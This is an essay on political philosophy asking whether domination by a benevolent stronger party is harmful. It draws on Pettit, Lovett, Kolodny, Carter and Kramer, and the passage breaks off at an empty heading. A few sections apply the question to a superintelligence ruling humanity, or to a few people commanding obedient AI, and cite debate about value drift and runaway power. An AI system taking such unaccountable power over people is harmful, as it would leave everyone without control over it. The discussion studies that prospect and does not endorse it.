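# Power imbalance as a harm in itself: being ruled by a stronger party that treats you well, from colonial empires to advanced AI

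## The question and the words it needs

A power imbalance is a relation in which one party can do far more to the other than the other can do in return. Parents have this kind of power over small children, and empires have it over their colonies. Nearly everyone objects when the stronger party abuses its position, but philosophers disagree about whether there is anything bad about living under a much stronger party that behaves well. They have mostly asked this about slaves, wives and subjects. Some writers now ask it about humanity as a whole, because a future AI system, or the people who control one, might hold more power than any ruler has had.

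The standard test case is the kindly master, a slaveholder who never interferes with the people he owns. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit said that for the Romans, having a boss, a *dominus*, was what made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master was kindly and gentle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the master happens to be well-meaning and mostly leaves his slaves alone, but the law lets him treat them more or less as he pleases, so he could start whipping them tomorrow for fun. To make the case cleaner, suppose he leaves them alone entirely, and they choose their own work, keep what they earn, and come and go as they like. What, if anything, can they complain of?

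Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated", and many people share the sense that slavery is badly wrong even when the master never uses a whip. It is hard to say what makes it wrong in that case, because real slavery involved kidnapping, rape and the sale of children, and it is difficult to think about any slaveholder without those coming to mind. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several things are wrong with them at once and any one might be enough to condemn them. So a strong reaction to a kind master does not by itself tell us which of those things we are reacting to.

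### Power, interference and domination

Power is an ability, and a party has it whether or not it uses it. One way to use it is interference, which means intentionally removing, worsening or misrepresenting another person's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. A neighbour who crushes your bicycle removes the option of riding it. If he slashes the tyre, he makes the option worse, because you have to repair the tyre before you can ride. If he convinces you that only idiots ride bikes, he misrepresents the option. Pettit also counts a credible threat to do any of these things as interference.

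This definition is limited because it does not count failing to help as interference. Tom O'Shea, who writes about domination in medical care, worries that it misses the power of people who can decline to drive a disabled patient to the clinic. A party that everyone relied on for food or medicine could do enormous damage by no longer supplying it.

Domination is being subject to another's uncontrolled power, whether or not the other uses it. Uncontrolled power is power to interfere that the people subject to it cannot check. Older texts call it arbitrary power, which can wrongly suggest that it is random. A slave who has spent years learning his master's moods may predict him very well, but the master's power is still arbitrary in the older sense because the slave cannot check it.

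Pettit gives a less extreme example. An employer could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government. At election time the employer lets the worker say anything, and the worker does. But the worker speaks by permission, and that is enough for domination, even though nobody has threatened anything. It would be enough even if the worker had no idea that the employer held this power. (The employer does have to know. Pettit's view is that someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not really able to.)

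Power imbalance and domination usually go together, but each can exist without the other. Andreas Schmidt imagines two gunslingers in a lawless place, exactly matched in skill. Either could kill the other, and neither can control what the other decides, so on Schmidt's account each dominates the other even though their power is balanced. Pettit gives an example of imbalance without domination. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Tonight Bob has more power than she does, but he is acting on her instructions, so she controls his power over her. The republican view (unrelated to the political party) holds that freedom is the absence of domination. It relies on the possibility of imbalance without domination to reconcile freedom with government, since a state is vastly stronger than any of its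 citizens, but perhaps they can jointly control it.

Many writers make injustice part of the definition of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry starts from the idea of an "unconstrained, unjust power". With that definition, asking whether domination is bad would be a bit like asking whether murder is wrong. Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, to mean unchecked, which leaves open whether domination harms the people on the kindly master's plantation.

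### Bad for someone, wrong, and bad in itself

Something can be bad for a person without anyone having wronged them, as when hail flattens a farmer's crop. It also seems possible to wrong someone without making their life go any worse, as you arguably do if you read their diary, tell nobody and leave no trace.

The same gap can exist on the plantation. Suppose the kindly master inherited it, and the law forbids him to free anyone. We might think that being owned is bad for the people there but find little to blame him for. Their complaint would be against the law and the people who uphold it. So when we ask what they can complain of, we are asking both whether being owned makes their lives worse and whether somebody owes them something different.

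Something is instrumentally bad if it is bad because of what it leads to, like a loaded gun in a house with children. It is intrinsically bad if it is bad in itself, and the usual example is pain. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, applies this distinction to hierarchies. An instrumentalist objects to them because they produce oppression, constrain freedom and damage people's sense of their own worth. A non-instrumentalist shares these objections but holds that hierarchies are also objectionable in themselves.

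The natural way to test whether something is intrinsically bad is to take away its bad effects and see whether any objection remains. The example of the kindly master applies this test to slavery. The test is not neutral, though, because people disagree about what counts as an effect. Sharp lists constrained freedom among the consequences of hierarchy. On the republican view, by contrast, to be unfree is to live under uncontrolled power, so nobody could take away the unfreedom while leaving the master's power in place.

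### Four claims that people run together

Someone who objects to the kindly master might be claiming any of four things.

The most modest claim is that the imbalance is dangerous. The master is kind today, but he may run into debt, grow bitter with age, or die and leave everything to a less kind heir. This is the problem of value drift, a change over time in what a powerful party, or its successors, wants. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…*, a debate between the pseudonymous writer cousin_it and Seth Herd, cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute and less accountable the power over them was, and that even a well-meaning ruler might come to see other people as less important or less real. This objection to the imbalance is purely instrumental because it depends on likelihoods. Evidence can strengthen or weaken it, and proof that the master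 would always stay kind and have no worse successor would refute it. Pettit distinguishes such a "probability-based" concern from a "power-based" one, which remains however unlikely the stronger party is ever to act.

Republicans make the bolder claim that an imbalance of power makes the weaker party unfree if that party cannot control it. They accept that a kind master's slaves are better off than a brutal master's, but deny that they are freer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism, a reform that reduced the master's authority would make the slaves freer, whether or not it improved their overall well-being. A sceptic can accept this use of the word "free" and still ask why this kind of freedom should matter to someone whose daily life would be the same without it.

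Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the problem is inferiority. In *The Pecking Order*, a short summary of his book of that name, Kolodny (2024) argues that people have a distinctive objection to being set beneath another in a social hierarchy, and that neither the fair distribution of goods nor the protection of natural rights can explain it. Caste shows how this objection differs from the complaint about freedom. A person of low caste may have no particular master who can order them about, yet every member of the higher caste counts as their superior. Pettit treats inferiority and domination as separate complaints, but Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, describes worries about domination as "an unstable amalgam" of worries about hierarchy and about having one's boundaries invaded.

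Sharp doubts that the explanation can stop at inferiority. Kolodny can point to an interest behind people's claims to have their lives improved, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but Sharp finds no such interest behind the claim against inferiority. So Kolodny may have described something people owe one another without showing that lacking it makes anyone's life worse.

The remaining claim is that an imbalance can deny a people self-determination, meaning control over its own political life. A colony illustrates this better than a plantation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an empire gives its colonial subjects no political rights but, out of benign neglect, mostly leaves them alone. They revolt, win, and set up a government that interferes in their lives more than the empire did. Many people would still say the former subjects had gained something. The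 entry uses the example to support the republican idea of freedom, but it works equally well for a claim about peoples, in which the harm falls on the colony as a whole as well as on each person in it.

Whether self-rule is a separate matter from domination depends on how one defines domination. In his earlier work, Frank Lovett, another republican, defined it as power that publicly known rules do not reliably constrain. He described a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. On his definition, this reform reduces domination, but the subordinate groups still have no say in the rules, so a complaint about self-rule would remain. Pettit goes further and wants the people subject to a power to control it, which makes the two complaints nearly the same. Kolodny is suspicious of the collective version of the complaint about self-rule. He holds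 that any objection to a social structure must in the end be some individual's objection, and he has doubts about the value of belonging to a polity that governs itself through deliberation.

### The view that only welfare counts

The opposing view is that a power imbalance is bad only to the extent that it makes the subjects' lives worse, or is likely to. Its supporters accept the claim about danger but think the other claims are either mistaken or indirect ways of talking about welfare.

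People who hold the welfare-only view can still condemn slavery as it has actually existed, because they can count fear, humiliation, wasted talent, the constant work of keeping a master happy, and the risk of all these. They deny only that any complaint remains once all of these are gone. On their view, if the kindly master is exactly as described and certain to stay so, and the people he owns lack nothing that would make their lives go better, emancipating them would change little beyond their legal status. A real master might change, so emancipation would also give his slaves insurance against that. Anyone who thinks emancipation would give the kindly master's slaves something beyond insurance rejects the welfare-only view and has to explain what else they would gain.

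Herd's longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, comes close to this view in how it judges possible futures. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) It calls a future good if it has high total approval from the people and other sentient beings living in it, and would also win the approval of many of the most thoughtful people alive now. This standard differs slightly from the pure view because it also counts the approval of people outside that future, and because people can approve or disapprove of things for reasons other than their own welfare.

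### Two cases involving AI

The question about the kindly master now has two versions that involve AI. In one, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, has power over all of humanity and treats it well. In the other, a few ordinary humans have power over everyone else because they control obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does whatever they intend.

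Advanced AI could create a larger gap in ability between ruler and ruled than any in history. Herd points out that past rulers needed their subjects' labour and at least some of their loyalty, and that none was ever secure against overthrow or death. They also depended on advisers who had every reason to flatter them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need no human labour and fear no rebellion, and could get accurate advice on request. Herd also expects AI at that level to be able to invent new weapons and build better AI, which could extend the ruler's lead further. An article on the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* page argues that human minds may be very far from the physical limits of thought, and that progress towards those limits could accelerate once machines are better than people at designing smarter machines. Colonised peoples could get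 rifles and learn to use them, but it is hard to see an equivalent against an opponent that thinks far better than any human can. For cousin_it the situation would be "historically new, but not 100% new", and a runaway lead is far from certain if AI is spread widely, because everyone else's defences would improve at the same time. These arguments concern systems that do not exist yet, and no measurements support them.

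An objection to one of these futures may not apply to the other. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to one another. If that is right, a superintelligence apparently could not make anyone its inferior, however powerful it became, but a person commanding obedient AI could. Domination in Pettit's sense has no such restriction, since it requires only an agent, individual or collective, that can interfere more or less at will.

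## The view that living at another's mercy is a loss of freedom

Modern interest in the republican view began largely with Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, and Philip Pettit. Frank Lovett has since defended a version that differs from Pettit's on an important point. Skinner writes about dependence on another person's goodwill and Pettit writes about domination, but Pettit sees no real difference between the two. Skinner calls the opposite condition independence. Pettit prefers the older word "independency", because "independence" can suggest self-sufficiency, and republicans don't object to needing other people's help. They object when what you can do depends on what somebody else happens to want.

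### Pettit's definition

By Pettit's definition in *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. His 1996 definition, which Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, used the perhaps clearer phrase "with impunity and at will" instead of "on an arbitrary basis".

Suppose Ruth and Denise are clerks who do the same job at the same firm, for the same pay and under a manager who likes them both. The firm can dismiss Ruth only for reasons listed in her contract, such as theft, and she can appeal to an outside tribunal that can give her the job back. The firm employs Denise at will, which means it may fire her for any reason or none, and she may quit on the same terms (Anderson 2022, *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*). The manager has never threatened either of them.

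Now each of them thinks of writing to the local paper in support of a strike. The manager cannot stop Denise from posting a letter, but he can fire her for it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, treats a penalty as replacing one option with another. "Write the letter" becomes "write the letter and lose your job", which is a different option for anyone who cares about the job. (A bonus for keeping quiet would not interfere with her, because she could turn it down. It would only add an option.) So the manager has the capacity to interfere, and he has it on an arbitrary basis because he need not give a reason and nobody can overrule him. The choice is also one that Denise is in a position to make. If she had never learned to write, she would have a different problem, since on Pettit's view the question of who controls a choice arises only for someone capable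 of making it.

To do the same to Ruth, the manager would have to invent a theft and convince the tribunal. He might succeed, so she is not perfectly safe, but Pettit treats domination in a choice as a matter of degree. The degree depends, among other things, on how heavy a penalty the stronger party can impose, how many obstacles they face, and whether their power comes from a lasting advantage or a lucky moment. The manager has a lasting advantage over Denise and faces almost no obstacles.

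Denise can quit whenever she likes, but how much this protects her from the manager's power depends on what other jobs she could get. In his early work, Lovett held that a person who can easily leave a relationship depends on it very little, probably too little to be dominated. If Denise could walk into an equally good job tomorrow, the manager's power over her would hardly matter. But if every other firm in town also hires at will, she can only exchange one such manager for another. Nineteenth-century labour reformers made this complaint about wage work in general. One wrote in the *Journal of United Labor* that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Pettit and Lovett think that only agents can dominate, and that structures like the labour market make it easier for them to do so.

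Denise's pay does not make up for her position either. As Anderson describes the usual defence of at-will employment, workers and employers bargain from a starting point at which either side can end the job, and workers are assumed to get something in return for anything more the employer wants, such as late hours. The power to dismiss is part of that starting point, so nothing in the bargain compensates Denise for living under it.

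By 2012 Pettit preferred the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination explains that people naturally contrast arbitrary power with power used for good reasons, which makes domination sound like a moral charge about how somebody behaves. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. The manager has the first over Denise even if he would dismiss her only for excellent reasons. Pettit's earlier work had also linked arbitrariness to whether a power has to follow the interests that the people under it would themselves avow. With "uncontrolled", we can ask whether those people have any control over the power without first settling what their interests are.

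### Freedom that survives a change of heart

Both women can currently write their letters and keep their jobs. Republicans say this is not enough for freedom, because freedom has to survive a change in the stronger party's wishes. Philosophers call this the robustness requirement. To apply it to Denise, we keep the contracts, the law and the labour market fixed and vary only what the manager wants. Suppose his brother owns the factory where the strike is happening, and he comes to hate strikers. Ruth can still write her letter and come to work on Monday, but Denise can't count on that. So on the republican view Denise lacks the freedom even now, when the manager has no feelings about strikes.

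If Denise's letter appears only because the manager doesn't mind, he still decides whether it appears. Pettit calls this standby control. Joseph Priestley applied the same reasoning to the lightly taxed American colonies in 1769, arguing that whatever power let the people of England demand a single penny from the colonists would also let them take "the last penny they have".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism, republicans therefore aim to make a master less of a master, by reducing either his uncontrolled power or his subjects' dependence on him. By contrast, advice books for princes tried to make rulers better people. Republicans also disagree with Jeremy Bentham, who thought that every coercive law takes away some liberty. They see the law that stops the firm from dismissing Ruth at will as part of her freedom.

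If freedom had to survive every change in other people's wishes, it could easily become impossible to achieve. Keith Dowding points out that whatever you want to do, some group of people could always stop you if they acted together. If that amounted to domination, everyone would be dominated all the time and there would be no point in complaining. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the manager to dismiss Denise, because he exists, has the power and knows he has it. It is also possible *that* parliament will one day abolish Ruth's tribunal and leave her in Denise's position. Ruth has reason to worry about that to the extent that it is likely, but nobody has that power over her yet.

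The distinction gets harder to apply when the possible dominator is a crowd. A classroom of students could physically throw out their professor, but no student has any reason to expect the others to join in. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, however, any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to help remove him. Lovett calls such a group a latent team because its members have already solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. On this account, the people in the restaurant dominate the man, but the students don't dominate their professor. That seems right, but it makes domination depend on what people expect of one another, which can change quickly and is often hard to find out.

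Some critics, including the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman, also object that the republican view makes good care look sinister, because even a loving mother could hurt her baby. Pettit accepts that without laws or government, caring and uncaring parents alike would dominate their children. But laws against child abuse count as a check because they make abuse risky, even though they don't make it physically impossible. A mother who lives under such laws therefore dominates her child less than an equally loving mother who doesn't.

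The stronger party's self-restraint is not supposed to reduce domination. Pettit wrote in 2012 that domination continues unless external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it with one that is worse for the stronger party, or keep that party from thinking of it. An internal obstacle helps only if it disables the person, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A master's kindness therefore does not make his slaves any freer.

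This is the hardest part of the view to accept, and Pettit's 2024 chapter may soften it slightly. In it, how far one person dominates another can depend partly on how "psychologically congenial" the stronger party finds intrusion. By that measure, a master who would feel sick whipping someone is slightly less able to do it than a master who would enjoy it. Republicans could accept this and still say that both men's slaves are unfree. But it fits badly with the claim that the kind master's slaves are no freer than the cruel master's, and it suggests that there is no sharp line between a good character and an inability to do harm.

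### You cannot flatter your way to freedom

A critic could fairly say that republicans add robustness to the definition of freedom just to get the answer they want. Pettit tried to meet that charge in a 2011 argument against Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who defined freedom as the absence of interference by other people. Pettit tries to show that Berlin's reason for rejecting an older view of freedom is also a reason to require more than Berlin's definition does.

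On Thomas Hobbes's older view, an obstacle makes you unfree only if it stops you from doing what you want. Berlin thought this had an absurd consequence. A prisoner who longs to leave would become free if he taught himself to prefer life in his cell, even though the cell is still locked. Berlin concluded that to be free, you must have all the options open to you, including those you don't want to take.

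Pettit then adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors when he likes. He is in a bad mood and about to shut one, but you laugh at his jokes and praise how he runs the place, so he leaves it open. If freedom is just the absence of interference, you have made yourself freer by flattering him. Pettit finds this as absurd as the case of the contented prisoner. If the prisoner cannot become free by adjusting his wishes to suit the lock, you should not be able to become free by adjusting your behaviour to suit the doorkeeper. So freedom requires open doors and also, in a phrase from the 2011 paper that Hamilton quotes, "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

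Many real people are in the flatterer's position. Pettit had earlier written about someone who heaps praise on a belligerent spouse to avoid an outburst. Denise might do something similar at work by agreeing with the manager about football and keeping her opinions on strikes to herself, and if Berlin is right, being good at this makes her freer.

The first step of the argument is very hard to reject. The second depends on how alike the two cases are, and they differ because flattering the doorkeeper keeps the door open, whereas a prisoner who learns to love his cell is still locked in. A defender of Berlin could compare the flattery to bribing a guard, which can be a way of getting free.

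Pettit could fairly reply that the bribe makes the prisoner free because he leaves and never has to see the guard again. If he had to pay the guard every morning to unlock his cell, we would hesitate to call him free, even if he spent every day outside. We might hesitate because of the guard's continuing power, as Pettit thinks, or just because of the payments, which a follower of Berlin can treat as a penalty. The doorkeeper example has the same ambiguity, since flattery is also something given in exchange for an open door.

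The argument from flattery doesn't apply directly to a kindly master's slaves, because they don't have to flatter him to be treated well. It needs the further premise that if goodwill you have worked for cannot make you free, goodwill you got by luck cannot either. That seems plausible, since it would be odd if a doorkeeper's favour made people free when they got it by luck but not when they won it by charm.

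According to Boccacci's *Domination and Freedom* (2023), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the likelihood of interference can explain whatever freedom the slaves lack.

### The eyeball test

Anyone who gets to a café before you can take the last seat, and you have no control over whether they do. Republicans need to distinguish this from the power of a slaveholder. Pettit does so by asking what makes someone a free person, rather than what makes a particular choice free. Under his "eyeball test", you are a free person if you can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere with you.

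The test concerns a person's reasons, and feelings can be a poor guide to them. Denise may be brave enough to tell the manager what she thinks of him, but she still has good reason to keep quiet. Ruth may blush whenever he walks past, and a tribunal can't prevent that, but blushing doesn't count against her freedom. Deferring to someone because you want them to love you doesn't count against it either.

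Pettit uses the test to settle which choices need protection. Everyone must be able to make them at the same time, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road you like. They must also keep their appeal when many people make them, which rules out speaking whenever you like at a public meeting. That leaves a fairly familiar list of basic liberties, including speech, religion, association, movement and changing jobs. He also uses the test to settle how much protection is enough. Nobody needs complete security, and sometimes the prospect of social disgrace will restrain a rich neighbour as well as a law would. People do need food, housing and medical care, because someone without them may have to accept whatever terms a benefactor sets. Beyond that, some people can own private planes while others don't, as long as the owners get no power over everyone else's basic liberties.

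Under Pettit's eyeball test, people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A kindly master's slaves are supposed to fail the test, but it is not clear that they do if he is certain to stay kind, since they may then have no good reason to fear him. Pettit can say that the master's power is itself a reason for deference, however he is disposed to use it. But someone who doubts that unused power matters will doubt this as well, so the test cannot persuade them. It works better as a way of deciding how much protection people need once we already accept the republican view. Niko Kolodny and Dorothea Gädeke, in different ways, object mainly to unequal status, and the image of looking someone in the eye suits their views at least as well as it suits Pettit's.

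### Public rules or control by the people affected

Republican theorists agree that power needs a check, but Lovett thinks reliable public rules are enough, while Pettit wants the people under the power to control it. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett tests both views on the case of a ruling group that lets independent judges enforce its written privileges. The group agrees to this because the rules will still favour it, so it expects to lose little.

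Suppose the ruling group are landowners and everyone else is a tenant. Before the reform, a landowner takes as much of the harvest as he wants. Afterwards, the code entitles him to a third of the harvest and twenty days of labour a year, and a judge will rule against him if he asks for more. The tenants had no part in writing the code.

They have still gained something important. They can plan for the winter and refuse the extra day, and they no longer need to keep the landowner in a good mood. Lovett's view explains this well. He even accepted that Jim Crow and apartheid might have stopped being systems of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though they would have remained oppressive for other reasons. He also thought that if democracy is the best protection against domination, we should have to show this by argument, whereas a definition like Pettit's makes it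 true from the start.

Pettit's side can reply that it matters who can rewrite the code. If the landowners can meet next spring and raise their share to a half, each tenant has escaped the whims of one landowner but is still subject to the wishes of all of them together. The theorist Gwilym David Blunt makes the related point that rules are a good remedy when your neighbour has a pile of weapons and you have none, but help less when the whole system exists to benefit his group and its members can adjust it.

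Lovett can answer this because he requires the constraints to hold up across a wide range of changes in circumstances. A code that the landowners can repeal whenever they like is not much of a constraint, so the tenants can count as dominated on both views. The two views disagree only if the code is so well entrenched that the landowners could not change it even if they wanted to. Then the tenants are badly treated, but it is hard to say whose will they are living under. Pettit could point to the state that enforces the code, an agent the tenants don't control. But if its officials have no discretion either, the tenants' complaint seems to be more about injustice, or about having no say, than about being at somebody's mercy. Lovett seems to have the better account of this version, but it is also the less realistic one, since a ruling group that can no longer change its own privileges has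 given up more than Lovett's landowners thought they were conceding.

Rules can also leave people very little room to live as they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism describes a hypothetical community that regulates every detail of life by well-known, non-arbitrary rules. Its members would be largely free from arbitrary power, but most of us would not want to join them. This suggests that being left alone has some value of its own, though republicans disagree about how much.

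For his alternative to work, Pettit has to explain how millions of people can control a state. When Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, she can tell him what to do with it, but no citizen can instruct a government like that. Pettit proposes that citizens share control equally through elections, limits on officials such as entrenched rights, and contestation, the ability of those under a power to challenge its decisions and have them changed. His standard for success is the tough-luck test. When a law goes against you, you should have reason to think you may just have been unlucky, and that the decision did not come from people hostile or indifferent to your interests. The tenants' situation fails this test even under the entrenched code, because the people who wrote the code designed it to benefit someone else.

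Critics reply that one vote among millions isn't control in any ordinary sense. If Pettit says that a fair share of control is enough, he brings a moral idea, fairness, into a definition that he wanted to keep descriptive. Thomas Simpson also objects that if the people can act together strongly enough to control their government, they can act together against any one person, so everyone is dominated by everyone else. Lovett and Pettit defend the republican view against him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Part of Pettit's answer is that people could summon the broad support needed to resist a government only for complaints against the government, not to persecute a neighbour. That is reasonable for most people in a fairly tolerant country, but much less reassuring for members of a widely hated minority, whose neighbours may already know that they can count on one another's help.

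## The view that only likely interference counts

The main liberal critics of the republican view, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, agree that having a master usually makes people less free. They think they can explain why without counting power that nobody is at all likely to use.

Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes Carter and Kramer as holding that how free you are depends on the range of movements that nothing physically prevents you from making. Threats seem to be a problem for this view, because a highwayman who demands your money or your life doesn't physically prevent you from keeping your money or from staying alive. Carter and Kramer reply that he does prevent you from doing both together, so a measure of freedom should count the combinations of actions open to you as well as the single actions.

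### Counting combinations

A slave who can travel to the next town or stay at home, and can defer to his master or not, has four combinations of options. If his master lets only deferential slaves travel, the slave loses one combination, travelling without deferring. Each option is still open separately, since he can travel if he defers and can refuse to defer if he stays at home. The number of lost combinations grows quickly as choices are added. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, and the same rule would remove 256 of them.

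This gives Carter and Kramer a good answer to Pettit's argument about flattering the doorkeeper. Over the whole day, you could flatter him and go through, flatter him and stay, or stay without flattering him, but you could never go through without flattering him. Flattering him uses one of the three combinations you already had and doesn't give you the fourth. Pettit's argument may still work against cruder ideas of non-interference, but not against this one.

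Carter and Kramer also count future freedoms. Boccacci explains that on their measure you either have a present freedom or you don't, but a future freedom counts in proportion to how likely you are to have it. Suppose the master demands no deference now, but there is a one-in-ten chance that he will by next spring. Travelling next spring without deferring then counts as nine-tenths of a combination, and on a simple version of the sum the slave has 3.9 combinations instead of 4.

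So a slave can lose freedom on the liberal measure without suffering any actual interference. A master who can do as he likes will nearly always pose some noticeable risk, and his slaves will nearly always have to watch what they do around him. In almost every real case, the two sides agree that the master makes his slaves less free.

The liberal and republican views disagree about a master who does not care what his slave does, attaches no penalty to any combination, and has no real chance of ever doing so. On the liberal measure, the slave still has all four combinations and has lost no freedom. On the republican view, as Pettit puts it, any degree of domination reduces freedom, however much latitude the master gives. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether republicans and liberals are defining the same thing differently or describing two things that usually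 occur together. This case suggests that they are describing two things, because the slave is dominated without losing any freedom on the liberal measure.

The liberal measure has the uncomfortable consequence that emancipation could make a slave less free. Michael Harbour imagines a slave whose master hardly ever asks for her services and gives her plenty of resources to use as she likes. She has no working skills, and if he freed her, she would be destitute and other people would interfere with her constantly. She would then have fewer combinations of actions open to her than she has as a slave.

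Liberals can reply that poverty would be what reduced her freedom, and that she would have even more freedom if he freed her and let her keep the resources. That seems right, but it doesn't identify anything she lacks now that a penniless free woman has. Boccacci, who accepts the liberal measure, tries to fill this gap by arguing that domination lowers the *value* of freedom even when it doesn't change the amount. We value having many options partly because it makes our choices our own doing. As Thomas Hurka puts it, someone with ten options gets to say no nine times. A slave can say no nine times only because her master allows it, so on Boccacci's view her choices mean less.

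This argument works for ordinary masters, whose slaves do find it harder to plan and to respect themselves. It works less well for a master who will certainly never interfere. The claim that his slave's choices mean less because he could have prevented them is very close to the republican claim that liberals were supposed to be avoiding, and someone who rejects one will probably reject the other.

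### The gentle giant

Kramer's best example is a giant born in a village, strong and clever enough to subjugate everyone there. She loathes the idea of interfering with anybody, so she moves to distant hills where she won't meet the villagers. The chance that she will ever restrain anyone is effectively zero. Republicans seem committed to saying that she makes the villagers unfree, since she could return and do whatever she wanted to them. Kramer thinks this is plainly wrong, and concludes that only the use of power, or its probable use, reduces freedom.

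Most people will agree with Kramer about the giant, but perhaps partly because the giant has moved away. She also has no legal claim on the villagers, and they owe her no obedience. To test whether her distance affects our judgement, we can imagine that she moves back to the village. She buys bread there and walks past people's houses, and it is just as certain as before that she will leave everyone alone. The case now feels a bit less obvious, although she still stops nobody from doing anything.

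Boudewijn de Bruin gives a still closer example. Tania stands in front of the lift in Sue's building, blocking the button, and steps aside whenever Sue approaches. No law restrains Tania, and she could keep Sue from going home if she wanted to. Republicans hold that Sue would be freer if Tania didn't exist, while liberals hold that it would make no difference. Tania's case is harder for liberals than the giant's because stepping aside looks like giving permission. But if Tania is certain to step aside, it is hard to name anything Sue can't do.

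Republicans can also accept that the giant makes the villagers less free. Skinner has to accept this, because he holds that arbitrary power takes away liberty merely by existing, however unlikely anyone is to use it. This view is consistent, but it implies that people could lose all their freedom permanently without anyone ever noticing. Anyone who accepts that implication needs to explain why we should mind such a loss.

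### Does everyone dominate everyone else?

The giant example doesn't show that republican freedom is unattainable, because there are no giants. Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that even if there were, a state might be able to hold one down, as in Lilliput. But the coalition problem, Dowding's point that some group could always stop you, might show that republican freedom is unattainable.

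Christian List and Pettit answered that a group can dominate only if it is an agent in its own right, with reasonably consistent judgements and purposes and a way of acting on them. This includes companies and states but not a crowd of strangers. Simpson objects that republicans can't consistently give this answer, because they rely on the people to keep the state from dominating anyone, if necessary by rising against it, and the people are not an organised agent either.

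Simpson develops the objection with a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two are. In one version, one master wants to attack him and the other two refuse to help. The slave is clearly at the mercy of the two who refuse, since either could bring on the attack by changing his mind. In the other version, all three are benevolent. Two of them would now have to change their minds before he could be attacked, but he still has reason to stay on good terms with his masters. Nothing holds them back except their own good nature, and Pettit has always denied that this is enough for the slave to be free.

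But everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is young, strong and armed with a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose the villagers have all sincerely given up caste, and he draws his water without fear. Only their convictions stop them from joining together to attack him. If convictions don't count as a check, the villagers dominate him, and any group of neighbours dominates each of its members.

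Simpson argues that people can have power as a group before they organise, though republicans might deny this. Holidaymakers, for example, could rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, and it would be odd to tell them that they can't save him because they haven't linked arms yet. And if unorganised citizens have no joint power, they can't resist the state, so everyone is dominated by the state instead of by their neighbours.

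Lovett and Pettit reply that people can lack an ability they could acquire. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two men who live nearby would both like to attack her, and each would gladly do it with a partner. But neither knows about the other, asking around would be dangerous, and they have no agreed time or place. As things stand, they can't attack her together. To dominate her, they would have to be a latent team, like the diners in the expensive restaurant who can count on one another's help.

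Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a simple game to show why wanting the same thing is not enough to give people the power to bring it about. Two people can stop you from doing something only if both make an effort. Each would gain *v* from stopping you and lose *c* by making the effort. If *v* is larger than *c* for both, both would be better off if they both acted. But someone who acts alone loses *c* and gains nothing, so if each expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, however large *v* is. In another stable outcome, each expects the other to act, and both do. Whether the pair can stop you therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

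This seems a good answer to the charge that everyone dominates everyone. The reformed villagers don't dominate the Dalit, because a villager who secretly went back to believing in caste would expect no help from the others. But where villagers commonly enforce caste rules, the people around the well can dominate him even if they themselves have no wish to.

This creates a problem, though. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave with three masters may have good reason to fear them even if they haven't yet worked out how to act together. They say that the masters don't dominate him in that case, and that he should fear the probability that they will get organised. But Carter and Kramer treat all unused power this way, so republicans have to explain why probability is what matters when two masters need a short conversation before they can attack, but not when one master needs only a change of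 mood. Having an ability does differ from being about to get it, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much to the slave.

The answer also gives other people's decency a larger role than Pettit wanted. The villager who relapses expects no help from his neighbours because he believes they are decent, so their decency protects the Dalit. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue, and credits Friedman and Eva Feder Kittay with already revising the idea of domination to allow for this. The revision would also ease Friedman's worry about care, since a carer's good character could then count even when no one else is present.

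None of this applies to a single party strong enough to act alone. A slaveholder needs a foreman to carry out his orders and courts to uphold his ownership, though he can usually count on their cooperation, whereas the giant doesn't need anyone. If a crowd doesn't dominate us when its members would struggle to coordinate, a party that never has to coordinate still does, however reliable its good will.

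### Threats that people can ignore

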